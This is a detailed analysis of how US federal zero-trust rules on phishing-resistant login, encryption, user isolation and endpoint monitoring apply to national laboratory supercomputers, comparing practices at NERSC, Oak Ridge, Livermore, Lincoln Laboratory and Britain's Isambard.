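| Livermore | PIN and one-time code, or a Kerberos ticket from Los Alamos or Sandia | Keys allowed between Livermore machines | No; some of its web tools accept PIV cards |

The table does not prove that any center is breaking its contract, because an authorizing official may have waived or tailored the requirement without publishing the decision. Livermore's classified machines come under separate rules. For those machines, Livermore Computing lists a fixed password as an alternative to the token for users from some other Energy Department sites.

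Login nodes are harder to impersonate over SSH because an SSH program remembers each server's digital fingerprint and warns the user if it changes. OLCF also publishes the correct fingerprints and tells users to stop if theirs doesn't match. These checks don't protect codes entered on websites, however. Oak Ridge users enter the same kind of passcode on a web portal, myOLCF, and NERSC users enter their password and code on a site called Iris. An attacker could copy either site, collect a fresh code and use it at once to log in over SSH, and the victim would see no fingerprint warning. The argument that phishing matters less for SSH than for websites might therefore justify only a narrower exemption than it first seems to.

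Berkeley Lab treats logins to its office systems and its supercomputer differently. In *Passkeys Lab-Wide Rollout Launch Starts in Operations*, its IT division announced a move to passkeys, which are phishing-resistant credentials stored on a phone, computer or security key. Operations staff began enrolling on April 13, 2026, and research divisions followed in May (Berkeley Lab, 2026). NERSC, on the same site, still gives its users instructions for one-time codes. Laboratory staff could also keep using codes during the transition, so the office systems did not yet meet the rule as written either.

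Other agencies have been slow too. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services issued its *CISO Memo 26-05* in July 2026, nearly two years after OMB's deadline. The memo sets requirements for phishing-resistant login and includes a process for formally accepting a system's risk when needed.

### How much room OMB left

OMB anticipated several of the laboratories' difficulties. Its answers give them some room, but not enough to cover the codes they use now.

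It is unclear whether an outside scientist is a "partner", OMB's term for users outside the agency whose access requires strong authentication. OMB lets each agency decide who its partners are. If a university oceanographer is a partner, the center must stop accepting her one-time codes. If she is a member of the public, the center may keep the codes but must also offer her a phishing-resistant method. It would be odd to treat her as a member of the public when she can run her own programs on 2,000 nodes. Even if the department did so, Oak Ridge and Argonne would have to add a phishing-resistant option, because their SSH instructions don't include one. The laboratories' own employees are contractors and are plainly covered however "partner" is defined, yet Oak Ridge staff can log in to the supercomputers with SecurID codes that their laboratory issues.

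OMB accepts that PIV cards will not suit every system and allows other phishing-resistant authenticators, including security keys and passkeys that follow the FIDO2 and Web Authentication standards. A researcher without a federal card could therefore use a security key or a suitable phone. DOE Order 205.1D also allows other credentials, but it requires the highest assurance level, which is stricter than OMB's rule and would exclude some passkeys, such as those a user can copy between devices.

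OMB also advised agencies to make their identity systems able to authenticate people who use scripts and command-line tools. It gave no exemption for systems that lack this support. Sshproxy comes close to what OMB described. A researcher whose home laboratory uses passkeys could log in through the browser without typing a code, then work on the command line as usual.

Anyone who copied the resulting key file could still use it for up to a day. OMB warned against a similar compromise. Some software for managing administrators' access issues short-lived credentials with only one factor. This software helps to protect powerful systems that are hard to modernize, but OMB said agencies should not use it as a general substitute for multi-factor authentication. The comparison is not exact, because NERSC's users do present two factors to get the key. A key that expires within a day is also much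 better than one that never expires.

### Checking the device

None of the four centers' login instructions mentions a check on the security of the user's computer. The instructions are mostly written for people who use their own equipment. NERSC distributes sshproxy for Windows, macOS and Linux, and Argonne's app runs on the user's phone. An ordinary SSH connection shows the server the user's network address and some details of the SSH software, but not whether the computer is patched or infected.

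Virtual desktops could satisfy the department's rule on equipment, since the laboratory would manage the computer that connects to the supercomputer. They would be awkward for a researcher who needs to move large files or run scripts from a university cluster. They can also interfere with phishing-resistant login. Berkeley Lab kept one-time codes available partly because some remote desktop configurations can't pass a passkey request back to the user's own device. A laboratory that adopts virtual desktops, the order's example for unmanaged laptops, might have to solve a new login problem.

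The order's phrase "other approved solutions" is broad enough to allow weaker arrangements. The responsible official could presumably approve direct SSH to a login node with a hardware token. That would comply with the order's wording on equipment, but the laboratory would still have no information about the user's laptop, so the arrangement would not meet OMB's requirement for a device signal.

Livermore's login requirements depend partly on where the user connects from. Users outside the laboratory must start a VPN to reach its unclassified Restricted Zone, then log in with a separate token for that zone. People who open the Collaboration Zone's web tools from the internet must pass an extra login page that users inside the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia networks do not see. These barriers make it harder for outsiders to attack the machines. But OMB wanted agencies to phase out network-level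 authentication, and Livermore still makes access easier for users on the internal networks.

### One strong login, then free movement

Once a user has logged in, the HPC overlay permits much of what supercomputer centers already do. The May 2025 draft by Guo and colleagues requires multi-factor authentication to enter the HPC system. After that, the user can connect from node to node under the same identity without repeating it. A user who switches to another identity, for example from an ordinary account to an administrator's, should authenticate again. Each organization can also choose to require a new login between zones.

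These provisions fall under NIST's control IA-2, which covers identifying and authenticating users. The draft's guidance on IA-2 calls for multi-factor authentication but does not require the method to resist phishing. A laboratory that uses one-time codes could therefore follow this guidance and still violate OMB's rule. The draft also advises centers that use PIV cards to consider other forms of multi-factor authentication for external users, because HPC systems have large and varied user groups.

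Ordinary users may move freely only within limits. They may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. They can read and write files through the file system but cannot log in to the storage servers, and only administrators may enter the management zone. One login therefore gives the oceanographer access to everything her job needs, but not administrative control of the machine.

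In the draft, Guo and colleagues are most candid about IA-11, the control that makes users authenticate again after a set time or event. A new login prompt can interrupt someone who is debugging a program, viewing a simulation or downloading many files, and it can break long-running connections. For this reason, they write, the time before a user must authenticate again "is often set to infinity". The control then remains in the system's security plan but never takes effect. Although this is formally tailoring, it amounts to a waiver unless another safeguard replaces the missing check.

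As a compensating control, the draft suggests a screen lock, which stops a passerby from using an open session on an unattended computer. The draft acknowledges, in its guidance on ending sessions, that this works only where the center can control the computer. A laboratory can enforce a screen lock on an employee's laptop but not on one that belongs to a university in another state. A lock also doesn't stop malware already running on the laptop. The control is weakest for outside users on their own equipment, which the laboratory also can't check at login.

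Administrators have less freedom than other users to stay logged in. The draft calls for normal re-authentication in the management zone and for administrators of the storage servers. This makes sense because a stolen administrator session could expose every project on the machine, and the interruptions would affect few people.

AC-2(5) requires users to log out when they are inactive, and AC-12 ends their sessions automatically. An idle session in an office usually means that someone has left their desk, but on a supercomputer it may mean that one node is waiting for another to finish its share of the work. Guo and colleagues therefore advise centers not to log out users in the computing zone while their jobs are running, and to end access to compute nodes only when the jobs finish. They accept automatic logouts in the access zone, but generally with a longer time limit than in an office.

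Users can also get around such limits with an institution's help. Livermore Computing suggests two SSH settings to visitors from Los Alamos and Sandia whose sessions are dropped for inactivity. The settings send a small message after each minute of silence, so that an idle connection appears active to the equipment along its path. This helps a scientist who is reading a long error log, but it also keeps a session open after the user has left for the day.

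### A five-day job under a 12-hour logoff

The 12-hour limit in Order 205.1D applies to the remote connection, which a supercomputer job does not need, so long jobs are still possible. Suppose the oceanographer logs in at 9 a.m. on Monday and submits a five-day run of her climate model on 2,000 nodes. The job waits in the queue until 3 p.m. and then starts.

At 9 p.m. on Monday, her SSH connection reaches the 12-hour limit and closes. The model keeps running because the scheduler started its programs on the compute nodes, independently of her login session. On Tuesday morning she logs in again with a new code, looks at the early results and logs out. The job ends at 3 p.m. on Saturday whether or not she is connected. The laboratory has followed the 12-hour rule, and she has spent only a few extra seconds a day complying with it. Many centers limit a single job to a day or two, so in practice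 she might submit a chain of shorter jobs, each continuing from the last one's saved state, which the scheduler would also start without her.

A stricter rule, requiring a login less than 12 hours old for every running process, would be much more disruptive. If she logged in when the job started, she would have to log in nine more times before it finished, five of them at 3 a.m. Missing one would stop all 2,000 nodes, and if the model saved its state every six hours, she could lose up to 12,000 node-hours of work. Her 3 a.m. login would show only that she still had her token, not that the program was behaving properly.

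Interactive work is harder to keep running after the connection closes. If she is debugging the model by typing commands on the compute nodes, the 9 p.m. logoff would normally end the programs she started from that session. She would lose her nodes and have to queue again. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues recommend programs such as tmux and GNU Screen. Tmux runs on the login node and keeps her command window open there after the SSH connection closes. The next day she can log in, reattach to the window and resume debugging where she left off. OLCF gives users instructions for tmux on one of its machines.

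This solution satisfies the 12-hour rule because she has to authenticate before she can see the window again. But the window and everything in it keep running overnight with her full rights. The logoff protects against someone who sits down at her unlocked laptop at 10 p.m., but not against an intruder's program already running in her name on the supercomputer.

### What a stolen session can reach

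If malware on the oceanographer's laptop copies her 24-hour NERSC key an hour after she gets it, the thief can log in as her for the next 23 hours unless the center restricts the key in some other way. A 12-hour logoff would close each connection, but the thief could open another with the same key. An SSH server normally checks a key's expiry date only at login, so a connection opened in the last hour could also stay open after the key expires.

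During that time the thief could read, change or delete any files that she can, including those her colleagues share with her, and use her project's computing time. The thief could also submit jobs that the scheduler would run in her name days later, after the key had expired. To remove the intruder, the center would have to revoke the key, cancel queued jobs and stop leftover processes.

At Oak Ridge, a thief would have a harder time getting back in, because every new connection needs a fresh code and users can't reuse an existing connection for new sessions. Malware that controls the laptop could still send commands through a connection the user has opened. Features that save researchers from repeated logins also help intruders. At Livermore, a user's keys may also work on the center's other machines on the same network, and the machines share home directories. An intruder with a Kerberos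 ticket stolen at Los Alamos could get into Livermore without a Livermore token until the ticket expired.

The thief should not be able to enter the management zone or become an administrator without another login. This holds only if the software has no flaw that gives an ordinary user root privileges and the machine isolates users on shared nodes from one another.

To counter stolen sessions, OMB proposes evaluating sessions continually after login. Jason Crenshaw, director of information security at Sandia National Laboratories, has publicly described such an approach. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he said users should get "just what you need, just in time" when they log in. He compared an ordinary network to a street where a visitor can see all 200 houses, and a zero-trust network to one where the visitor sees only the two he may enter. Crenshaw said Sandia had cut its firewall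 policies by 90 percent and moved toward security based on users and their behavior.

The 90 percent figure measures how much simpler the firewalls became, and is little evidence that intruders now get less far. Crenshaw was also speaking at an event held by Zscaler, a security company that works with Sandia. His examples concern access to the laboratory's networks and applications, and nothing in MeriTalk's report suggests that Sandia has extended the approach to jobs on its supercomputers. A center that did so would have to decide how to handle a running job when its owner's session looks suspicious. Canceling the job on a false alarm may destroy days of work, but letting it run may leave someone who stole the session with access to the supercomputer.

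### Isambard's combined design

Britain's Isambard supercomputers, at the University of Bristol, show what a center can do when it plans login and access limits together. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe the system that they built for Isambard-AI, which was to have 5,448 Nvidia processors, and for a smaller machine called Isambard 3. A researcher connects as follows:

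1. She runs a small program on her laptop, which sends her public SSH key and opens a login page in her browser.
2. She logs in with her university account through MyAccessID, a European service that connects research institutions' identity systems.
3. Isambard's project portal checks that she still has permission to use the machine and finds her account name for each active project.
4. Isambard signs her key and returns a certificate that is valid for a short time.
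5. Her SSH connection passes through a locked-down intermediate server, called a jump host, to the login node. The login node is not directly reachable from the internet.

NERSC's sshproxy works in a similar way, but Isambard ties the certificate more closely to the user's current permissions. The portal checks her projects each time she requests a certificate. She can't get another if the project ends, its leader removes her, or her university closes her account. Each project has its own Linux account, which helps keep its files separate from her other projects' files, although one certificate can cover all her active accounts.

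Isambard's operators also planned for stolen sessions. People outside the Isambard team can use a "kill switch" to cut off a flagged user's SSH access immediately or, in an extreme case, block everyone by shutting down the jump hosts. An outside company monitors the security logs around the clock. A stolen certificate would therefore expire soon, and someone could end the thief's connection before then. Alam and colleagues describe the switch as cutting connections, though, so stopping a job the thief had already submitted would need separate action.

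Administrators log in with hardware security keys and use a separate network, so their login would probably meet OMB's rule on phishing. Whether researchers' logins would meet it depends on how their universities authenticate them. Isambard requires multi-factor authentication, but a university could use one-time codes, which can be phished. People whose employers are outside MyAccessID, including equipment vendors and the UK's AI Safety Institute, get an account from a backup identity service. Alam and colleagues see the dependence on a limited federation as a weakness and call for international agreement on how far centers can trust one another's identity checks. The steps for SSH access don't include a check of the researcher's laptop, a gap the American centers share.

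Its builders finished in less than six months, but they had advantages that an established laboratory lacks: a small team, a new machine and few older services to keep running. In an early test at a conference, 45 trainees logged in and ran programs at the same time, a modest number for a national facility. People used to conventional supercomputers liked the new process less than others did. The team expected the many separate zones to become harder to manage as it added users and services.

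The design also changes much less beyond the login node. Isambard encrypts the traffic that carries logins and permissions. But Alam and colleagues note that supercomputer centers have not widely adopted encryption for high-performance networks and parallel file systems, because of concerns about speed and function. In 2024, their work on encryption and on separating users within the machine was still in progress.

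## Encryption and isolation inside the machine

Once a researcher's job starts, the messages between its compute nodes usually travel unencrypted. This practice conflicts with the general principle in OMB's memorandum, but the specific requirements with a 2024 deadline hardly affect it. Under NIST's HPC overlay, private internal networks can substitute for encryption. These networks keep outsiders away from the traffic but do little to stop an intruder who is already on a compute node. MIT Lincoln Laboratory partly addresses that problem by separating users from one another inside the machine, without encrypting their messages.

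### A broad principle and narrow orders

Young told agencies to encrypt and authenticate all traffic "as soon as practicable", including on their internal networks. For the period up to the deadline, however, she required them to encrypt only DNS queries, which look up the network address behind a name, and all web traffic, including the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The DNS requirement applied wherever agencies' technology supported it. She left email for further study because there was no dependable way to encrypt a message all the way from any sender to any recipient.

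On a supercomputer, these orders apply to users' web portals, the DNS servers in the management zone and any administrative software with a web interface. A laboratory could have met both orders on time without encrypting any messages between compute nodes, such as the values that an ocean model's nodes exchange at every time step.

Young also required each agency to write a plan for isolating its applications and environments, so that an intruder in one could not easily move to another. Agencies could divide the network, draw smaller boundaries around individual resources, or control access mainly through identity. They had to start carrying out the plan by the deadline but did not have to finish by then.

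The Department of Energy's own encryption rule covered all data, in transit and in storage, but only "if technically feasible". The department left out that qualifier for web traffic. For messages between compute nodes, feasibility depends mostly on speed.

### How compute nodes exchange messages

Most programs that run on many nodes use the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard set of commands for sending data between the processes of a job. In the ocean model, the process holding one patch of water uses a send command to pass on the values at the patch's edge, and the process holding the neighboring patch issues a matching receive command. Other MPI commands involve every process at once, for example when each has data to send to all the others.

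On an ordinary network, the kernel copies the outgoing data from the program's memory, divides it into packets and passes them to the network adapter. The kernel on the receiving node does the reverse. This copying takes processor time and delays the message. With remote direct memory access, the program registers a region of its memory with the adapter in advance. The adapter reads the data from that region, and the adapter at the other end writes it directly into the receiving program's memory. Neither kernel handles the message, so a software firewall in the kernel can't inspect it.

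Software encryption involves the processor in data transfers again. The sender has to encrypt every byte before the adapter can transmit it, and the receiver has to decrypt every byte before the program can use it. The faster the network, the larger the share of the total time this work takes. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) note in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that MPI neither encrypts data nor authenticates the processes at the other end, and that few sites have adopted extensions that do.

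### What encryption costs

Naser, Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications*, measured how much encryption slows MPI for people who want to run sensitive jobs in a public cloud. Earlier encrypted versions of MPI had serious flaws, and none could reliably detect tampering. The team built new versions with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides a message and reveals changes to it.

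The tests used a cluster of eight-core nodes with 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processors. In one test, two processes on different nodes passed a message back and forth at least 1,000 times. Another ran seven programs from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a standard set that imitates scientific applications, using up to 64 processes on eight nodes. The table shows the overhead with BoringSSL, one of the two fastest encryption libraries tested.

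| Test | 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 40 Gb/s InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|
| Back-and-forth messages of 256 bytes | 5.9% | 80.9% |
| Back-and-forth messages of 2 MB | 78.3% | 215.2% |
| Average for the application programs (64 processes) | 12.75% | 17.93% |

On InfiniBand, encryption more than tripled the time for large messages. The application programs slowed much less because they spend much of their time computing. Still, if every job took 18 percent longer, a supercomputer would complete about 15 percent less work. For the oceanographer, that would be like losing 300 of her 2,000 nodes. The comparison is rough because the tests used only eight nodes from 2020, and a much larger and newer machine could behave differently. The prototype also had no way to distribute encryption keys, so the researchers wrote the key into the source code.

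Supercomputer operators have faced slowdowns of this size from security measures before. According to Prout and colleagues, the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, reduced performance by 15 to 40 percent, and some industries were unwilling to accept the loss. An ocean model would still give the right answer with encryption, so calling encryption infeasible on these figures is a judgment about how much research time security is worth.

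A laboratory could avoid modifying MPI by using IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the network level. But Naser, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *CryptMPI* that IPsec reached only about a third of the speed of a 10 Gb/s Ethernet network with 1 MB messages. Running four streams of messages at once did not raise the total throughput.

Their own system, CryptMPI, divides a large message into pieces and encrypts several at once on processor cores that the application isn't using. The receiver can start decrypting the first pieces while the sender is still working on later ones. This approach requires spare cores, and the team's measurements of simpler encryption give an estimate of how many:

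1. On 40 Gb/s InfiniBand, encryption with one core at each end reduced the speed for 1 MB messages from 3.0 to 1.2 gigabytes per second. The time per megabyte rose from about 0.33 to 0.83 milliseconds.
2. The extra 0.5 milliseconds covers encryption by the sender and then decryption by the receiver. The two take about equally long, so each needs 0.25 milliseconds per megabyte. One core can therefore process about 4 gigabytes per second.
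3. A 100 Gb/s connection carries 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. Encrypting the outgoing data at that rate takes 12.5 ÷ 4, or about 3.1 cores, and decrypting the incoming data takes another 3.1.

A node would thus need about six cores to encrypt its full network traffic in software, which is most of an eight-core node but a modest part of a 64-core one. At 400 Gb/s, it would need about 25 cores. The actual need may be lower, because newer cores may encrypt faster and few programs fill the network in both directions all the time. But CryptMPI reports that each core after the first adds less speed, which would raise the number needed.

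These results apply only to encryption in software. A network adapter that encrypted data as it sent them could relieve the processor of most of this work, but its effect on performance would have to be measured separately. In the May 2025 draft of the HPC overlay, Guo and colleagues wrote that internal encryption may become feasible as hardware and software improve. An authorizing official therefore has good reason to reconsider internal encryption whenever a laboratory buys a new machine.

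### The private network as a substitute

For now, the draft overlay treats traffic differently depending on whether it crosses the edge of the supercomputer. Connections to the access zone from the internet or the laboratory's office network are external and must fully meet the usual encryption requirement, control SC-8(1). For internal connections, Guo and colleagues consider that encryption may not be practical yet. They suggest using private, non-routable networks, for example for MPI jobs, as a compensating control under SC-8. Routers do not forward traffic between these networks and the internet, so an outsider can't send data directly to a compute node and must first get in some other way, normally through the access zone.

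Guo and colleagues treat all four zones as "one unified system component" when discussing another control, CA-9, which normally requires an organization to authorize and document the connections between parts of a system. User programs on a supercomputer open and close connections constantly, so approving each one would be unworkable. The draft lets a site classify connections between a job's authorized processes as authorized internal connections if they stay within the computing zone.

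This solves the paperwork problem but relies on the trust in internal networks that Young wanted agencies to abandon. Under the draft, interfaces between parts of the system should still enforce rules about where data may flow, and a user's privileges in one zone may not automatically carry over to another.

Guo and colleagues are less lenient about stored data. Under SC-28, sites may protect different storage systems in different ways, depending on speed and risk. But the draft adds no HPC exception to SC-28(1), which requires encryption at rest, although the control lets each organization choose which information to encrypt. Disk encryption protects data on stolen or discarded drives, but it gives little protection against an intruder on a compute node, because the storage system supplies readable files to any node allowed to open them.

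### Inspecting a copy of the traffic

A private internal network makes the edge of the machine more important, but inspection there can slow large transfers. Under control AC-4, the draft lets a site use equipment at the edge to send a copy of incoming data to an intrusion detection system while the original continues at full speed.

However, this system detects an attack only after the data have gone through. If it needed two seconds to recognize a malicious transfer on a 100 Gb/s connection, up to 25 gigabytes could already have arrived. The site could then block the sender and isolate the files, but a firewall that held the data for inspection might have kept them out. The faster method seems reasonable for a trusted observatory that sends images every night, but it is riskier for a connection that can reach the management zone, where a short command could do great damage.

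Copying also doesn't make encrypted traffic readable, but a monitor can still record who connected, when, and how much data they moved. Young encouraged agencies to analyze this information. She advised them to avoid permanent keys that could decrypt traffic across the whole organization, because an attacker who obtained one could read all of it. She considered deep inspection more suitable for sensitive applications with a few predictable connections. That describes a supercomputer's management zone better than its access zone, where researchers connect from many places with many kinds of software.

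### What an intruder on one node can reach

Suppose a thief submits a job with the oceanographer's stolen login, and the scheduler starts it on a compute node. The thief has her ordinary rights but no administrator privileges. The private network no longer helps, because the thief's program is already on it.

With common default settings, the thief can see the commands other users are running on the same node and ask the scheduler about everyone else's jobs. The answers may include usernames, job names and the directories where people keep their work. The thief can read any file whose owner has made it readable to all users. If another researcher's program accepts network connections without a password, the thief can connect to it from a different node.

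Reading MPI messages between two other nodes is harder, since the network normally delivers each message only to its destination. Encryption would help most against this attack. Still, the defenses around direct memory access are not perfect, and Prout and colleagues cite 2021 research on ways to bypass them.

CryptMPI's designers assumed that an attacker could watch or alter network traffic but that the compute nodes were secure. Encrypting the messages would not hide the job list, close an unprotected network service or correct a careless file permission.

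The thief could do much more after finding a flaw that gave root privileges on the node. Root can read the memory of every program there, including its encryption keys and the messages it has already decrypted. Since the storage servers on most systems trust the node, the thief could also pose as other researchers and open their data. Neither a private network nor encrypted MPI would stop this. Young's principle calls for both authentication and encryption, and the lack of authentication may be the more serious gap inside a supercomputer.

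### Separating users at Lincoln Laboratory

The supercomputing center at MIT Lincoln Laboratory has focused on limiting what one ordinary user can do to another. Andrew Prout and Albert Reuther, the first two names on the center's paper, also helped write the HPC overlay. They and their colleagues argue that training researchers to write secure programs can't solve the problem, because most users are not professional developers and new students arrive every year. The center therefore tries to keep the machine safe even when users run insecure code, so that each user seems to have a private supercomputer.

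It begins by hiding users' activity from one another. A Linux setting hides other people's processes and commands, and a setting in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, hides their jobs. The Linux setting was already protecting the center from a Slurm vulnerability when the vulnerability was announced in 2020.

The scheduler also assigns each compute node to one user at a time, though several of the oceanographer's jobs can share a node. She can log in to a compute node only while she has a job running there. Hiding processes is still useful on login and data transfer nodes, where many people work at once.

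File permissions are stricter than on an ordinary Linux system. Root owns each user's home directory, so the user can't open it to others. The center has also modified the Linux kernel to stop ordinary users from making a file accessible to everyone. Colleagues can share data only through an approved project group, where a data steward, usually the project leader, decides who may join.

For network traffic, the center built what it calls a user-based firewall. A conventional firewall makes decisions based on network addresses and port numbers, which tell it little about a program that a researcher wrote that morning. Lincoln's firewall instead checks who owns the programs at both ends:

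1. A program on node A tries to connect to a program on node B.
2. The firewall on node B holds the request and passes it to a checking program.
3. The checking program asks node A which user owns the program making the request, and looks up the owner of the receiving program on node B.
4. The firewall allows the connection if both programs belong to the same user. It also allows it if the person connecting belongs to a project group that the receiving program's owner has chosen to admit.
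5. Once the connection is open, data pass through without further checks.

These checks would add overhead to the ocean model when its processes open their connections, but not at every time step. Each node becomes a zero-trust enforcement point that separates one user's programs from another's. This is much closer to what SP 800-207 describes than a private network alone is, even though the messages remain unencrypted.

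The firewall examines connections that use TCP and UDP, the two common internet protocols. It can't examine individual transfers by direct memory access, but most programs set those transfers up over a TCP connection first, and the firewall can refuse that connection. Programs that use InfiniBand's own connection manager avoid the check. Prout and colleagues also list two smaller gaps. Users can still see file names in shared temporary directories, and one type of connection between programs on the same node remains open.

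The larger weakness is root access. The firewall on node B relies on node A to identify the user, so an intruder with root on node A could presumably impersonate any user. Lincoln's design contains a stolen user account well, but it assumes each node's operating system is still trustworthy.

It also makes more work for staff and users. The center has to maintain its kernel changes, and it wrote special tools for support staff who need to see other users' processes or publish datasets for everyone. Some users may find the project groups bureaucratic. Giving each user whole nodes can leave cores idle when a user runs only a small job, though this wastes less than giving every job its own node.

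In return, the center reports better reliability. A job that uses up a node's memory can crash only its owner's other work, and two users who accidentally pick the same port number can't corrupt each other's data. Prout and colleagues base these conclusions on their experience running the system. They present no timing comparisons or simulated attacks, so their claims of low overhead and strong protection are less well supported than their description of how the system works.

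The draft overlay does not require laboratories to copy this design, but Guo and colleagues recommend "user isolation technologies" to limit harm from users' software, without naming specific ones. Lincoln has published the code for its firewall and file restrictions, so another center could test both on its own machine.

### Clearing GPU memory

Graphics processors (GPUs) need separate treatment because they keep no record of who owns the data in their memory. A job's data can remain there after the job ends, and the next user's program may be able to read it. A researcher who trained an AI model could leave part of it behind this way.

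Under control SC-4, the draft overlay tells sites to clear a user's data from GPUs and other accelerators before assigning them to another user. It makes no exception for performance. Lincoln Laboratory lets only the assigned user open a GPU during a job. When the job ends, the scheduler runs a script that follows the manufacturer's steps for clearing the GPU. This happens between jobs, so it does not slow running programs.

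Clearing data between jobs is enough only if users take turns. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, warns that AI data centers may divide one accelerator among several customers at the same time. One customer might then learn something about another's data while both jobs are running, either through a hardware flaw or through indirect signs such as timing.

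Guo and Tomlinson suggest one defense, confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data even from the operating system and the data center's staff. If it worked at full speed across thousands of nodes, it could also protect a scientific job from an intruder with root access to one of its nodes, which Lincoln's separation of users cannot do.

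## Endpoint agents, logging and user-written software

Separating users limits what an intruder can reach, but security staff still have to detect the intruder. In an office, they rely on monitoring software on every computer, a complete list of equipment, detailed logs and control over which programs may run. All of these are hard to apply to compute nodes, where a short interruption on one node can delay thousands of others and users run code they wrote themselves. NIST's HPC overlay therefore concentrates monitoring on the access and management zones, and an intruder's program on a compute node gets much less attention.

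### What agencies must install, count and record

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software continuously monitors a computer, collects data on its activity and responds to suspicious activity according to set rules. In October 2021, OMB directed civilian agencies to adopt EDR through memorandum M-22-01. The memorandum, Young's *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (2021), called for data from "the widest number of endpoints" and for CISA to have access to agencies' EDR tools so that it could look for attackers across the government. Three months later, M-22-09 made EDR part of the zero-trust strategy. Agencies were to build their device inventories partly with tools from CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program.

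The Energy Department's order is stricter on EDR because it requires monitoring software on all endpoints. The department also requires accurate, continually updated inventories of hardware and software. One clause on software covers programs subject to M-22-18, an OMB memorandum on secure software development. That clause has partly lost its basis because OMB withdrew the memorandum in January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

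In M-22-09, Young acknowledged that agencies may find no EDR tools that work on certain specialized systems, and gave mainframes and connected devices as examples. She said these systems are still at risk and may need other zero-trust defenses. She was also less concerned about devices such as thin clients, which do little computing of their own and so give an attacker less to misuse.

A compute node fits neither description well. It runs whatever code a user brings, so it is nearly the opposite of a thin client. Compatible tools also exist for at least some large clusters. The security company CrowdStrike describes how the AI cloud provider CoreWeave installed CrowdStrike's endpoint software on cluster worker nodes. HPC operators object mainly to the loss of speed, which Young's allowance does not mention. They would also struggle to argue that a compute node is not an endpoint, because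 M-22-01 lists servers among its examples.

### Why a short interruption slows the whole job

An EDR agent uses processor time. On an office laptop, it can take a hundredth of a second without the user noticing, but in the ocean model, the same pause on one node delays the neighboring nodes.

Suppose a job runs on 9,400 nodes, about as many as Frontier has, and all of them synchronize every 10 milliseconds. A security agent on each node interrupts the job for 10 milliseconds once a minute, at a random moment.

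1. A minute contains 6,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, so the chance that the agent interrupts a particular node during a particular step is 1/6,000.
2. The chance that all 9,400 nodes get through the step without an interruption is (1 − 1/6000)^9400, or about 21%.
3. The chance that at least one node loses time is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/6000)^9400, or about 79%.

Each node loses only 0.017% of its time to the agent. But 79% of the steps now take 20 milliseconds instead of 10, so the job takes about 79% longer. This estimate holds if each interruption falls within one step and delays it by the full 10 milliseconds. A real program would usually lose less time, because some interruptions would hit nodes that were already waiting.

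The slowdown depends heavily on the number of nodes and on how often they synchronize:

| Nodes in the job | Slowdown if they synchronize every 10 ms | Slowdown if they synchronize every second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 9,400 | 79% | 1.0% |

A laboratory that tests the agent on 100 nodes may miss problems that appear only on the full machine. Guo and colleagues note in the May 2025 draft of the overlay that a test system as large as the production machine is often impractical, so the laboratory may discover these problems only after installation.

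The timing of the agent's work matters as much as the amount. If the agents on all 9,400 nodes ran at the same moment, the job would lose only 10 milliseconds a minute. If each agent split its work into ten random bursts of 1 millisecond, almost every step would be delayed briefly, and the job would take about 10% longer. A site could also reserve one processor core on each node for the agent and other system tasks, but the job could not then use that core.

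*The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003) investigates why ASCI Q, an 8,192-processor machine at Los Alamos that was then the second-fastest supercomputer in the world, ran more slowly than expected. Using mathematical models, small custom tests, full applications and simulators, Petrini and colleagues found a serious problem that had escaped detection, and applications ran faster once they removed its source. The paper became a standard reference on system noise, the HPC term for background operating system activity that interrupts a program, and an EDR agent adds to that noise.

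### What monitoring costs in practice

There appears to be no public test of a commercial EDR agent on a national laboratory's compute nodes. CoreWeave reported no effect on performance, but its statement comes from CrowdStrike's marketing, without supporting measurements. Researchers who measured similar kinds of monitoring mostly found low overhead.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reports the most recent figures, for a system that supervises AI agents on supercomputers. The system monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file. A separate verifier checks at regular intervals that each agent is still behaving as approved. Monitoring made opening a file 24% slower, reading from one 28% slower, and connecting to another machine 4% slower. Whole jobs slowed much less because they spend only part of their time on these calls. With ten AI agents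 and a check every second, the overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly compute and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data.

More frequent checks catch a problem sooner but take more processor time. A check every 100 milliseconds detected a change after about 50 milliseconds and used 0.439% of the verifier's processor time. With a check every 10 seconds, detection took 5 seconds and used 0.0039%. Five seconds would be soon enough to catch someone mining cryptocurrency all night, but perhaps not someone copying a single small file.

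With a check every second, overhead on a mixed workload rose from 1.1% for ten AI agents to 4.0% for 500. These tests varied the number of agents, not the number of nodes in one synchronized job, so they don't rule out the kind of slowdown calculated above.

Two older studies also found low overhead. *Arhuaco* (2018) monitored the system calls of physics jobs on a five-machine test site, which slowed them by at most about 2.5% compared with unmonitored runs in the same software containers. Such jobs run independently, though, so a delay in one does not hold up the others. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) is more relevant to scale, although it tested a program that collects operating data from nodes, not a security tool. Overhead stayed below 3% for three scientific applications and hardly grew with the number of nodes. The paper also recommends sending monitoring data over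 a separate network connection to avoid competing with the application's messages.

These results suggest that a carefully designed monitor could run on compute nodes with a tolerable slowdown, but they don't show that a product designed for office servers could. Prout and colleagues warn that an effect too small to matter on a desktop can be catastrophic on an HPC system. They write that operators have sometimes avoided using several safeguards against the same threat because each one would slow the machine further. But they argue that many security measures don't reduce performance at all, and that some old compromises are no longer acceptable now that more kinds of people share these machines.

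### Scanning one copy for thousands of nodes

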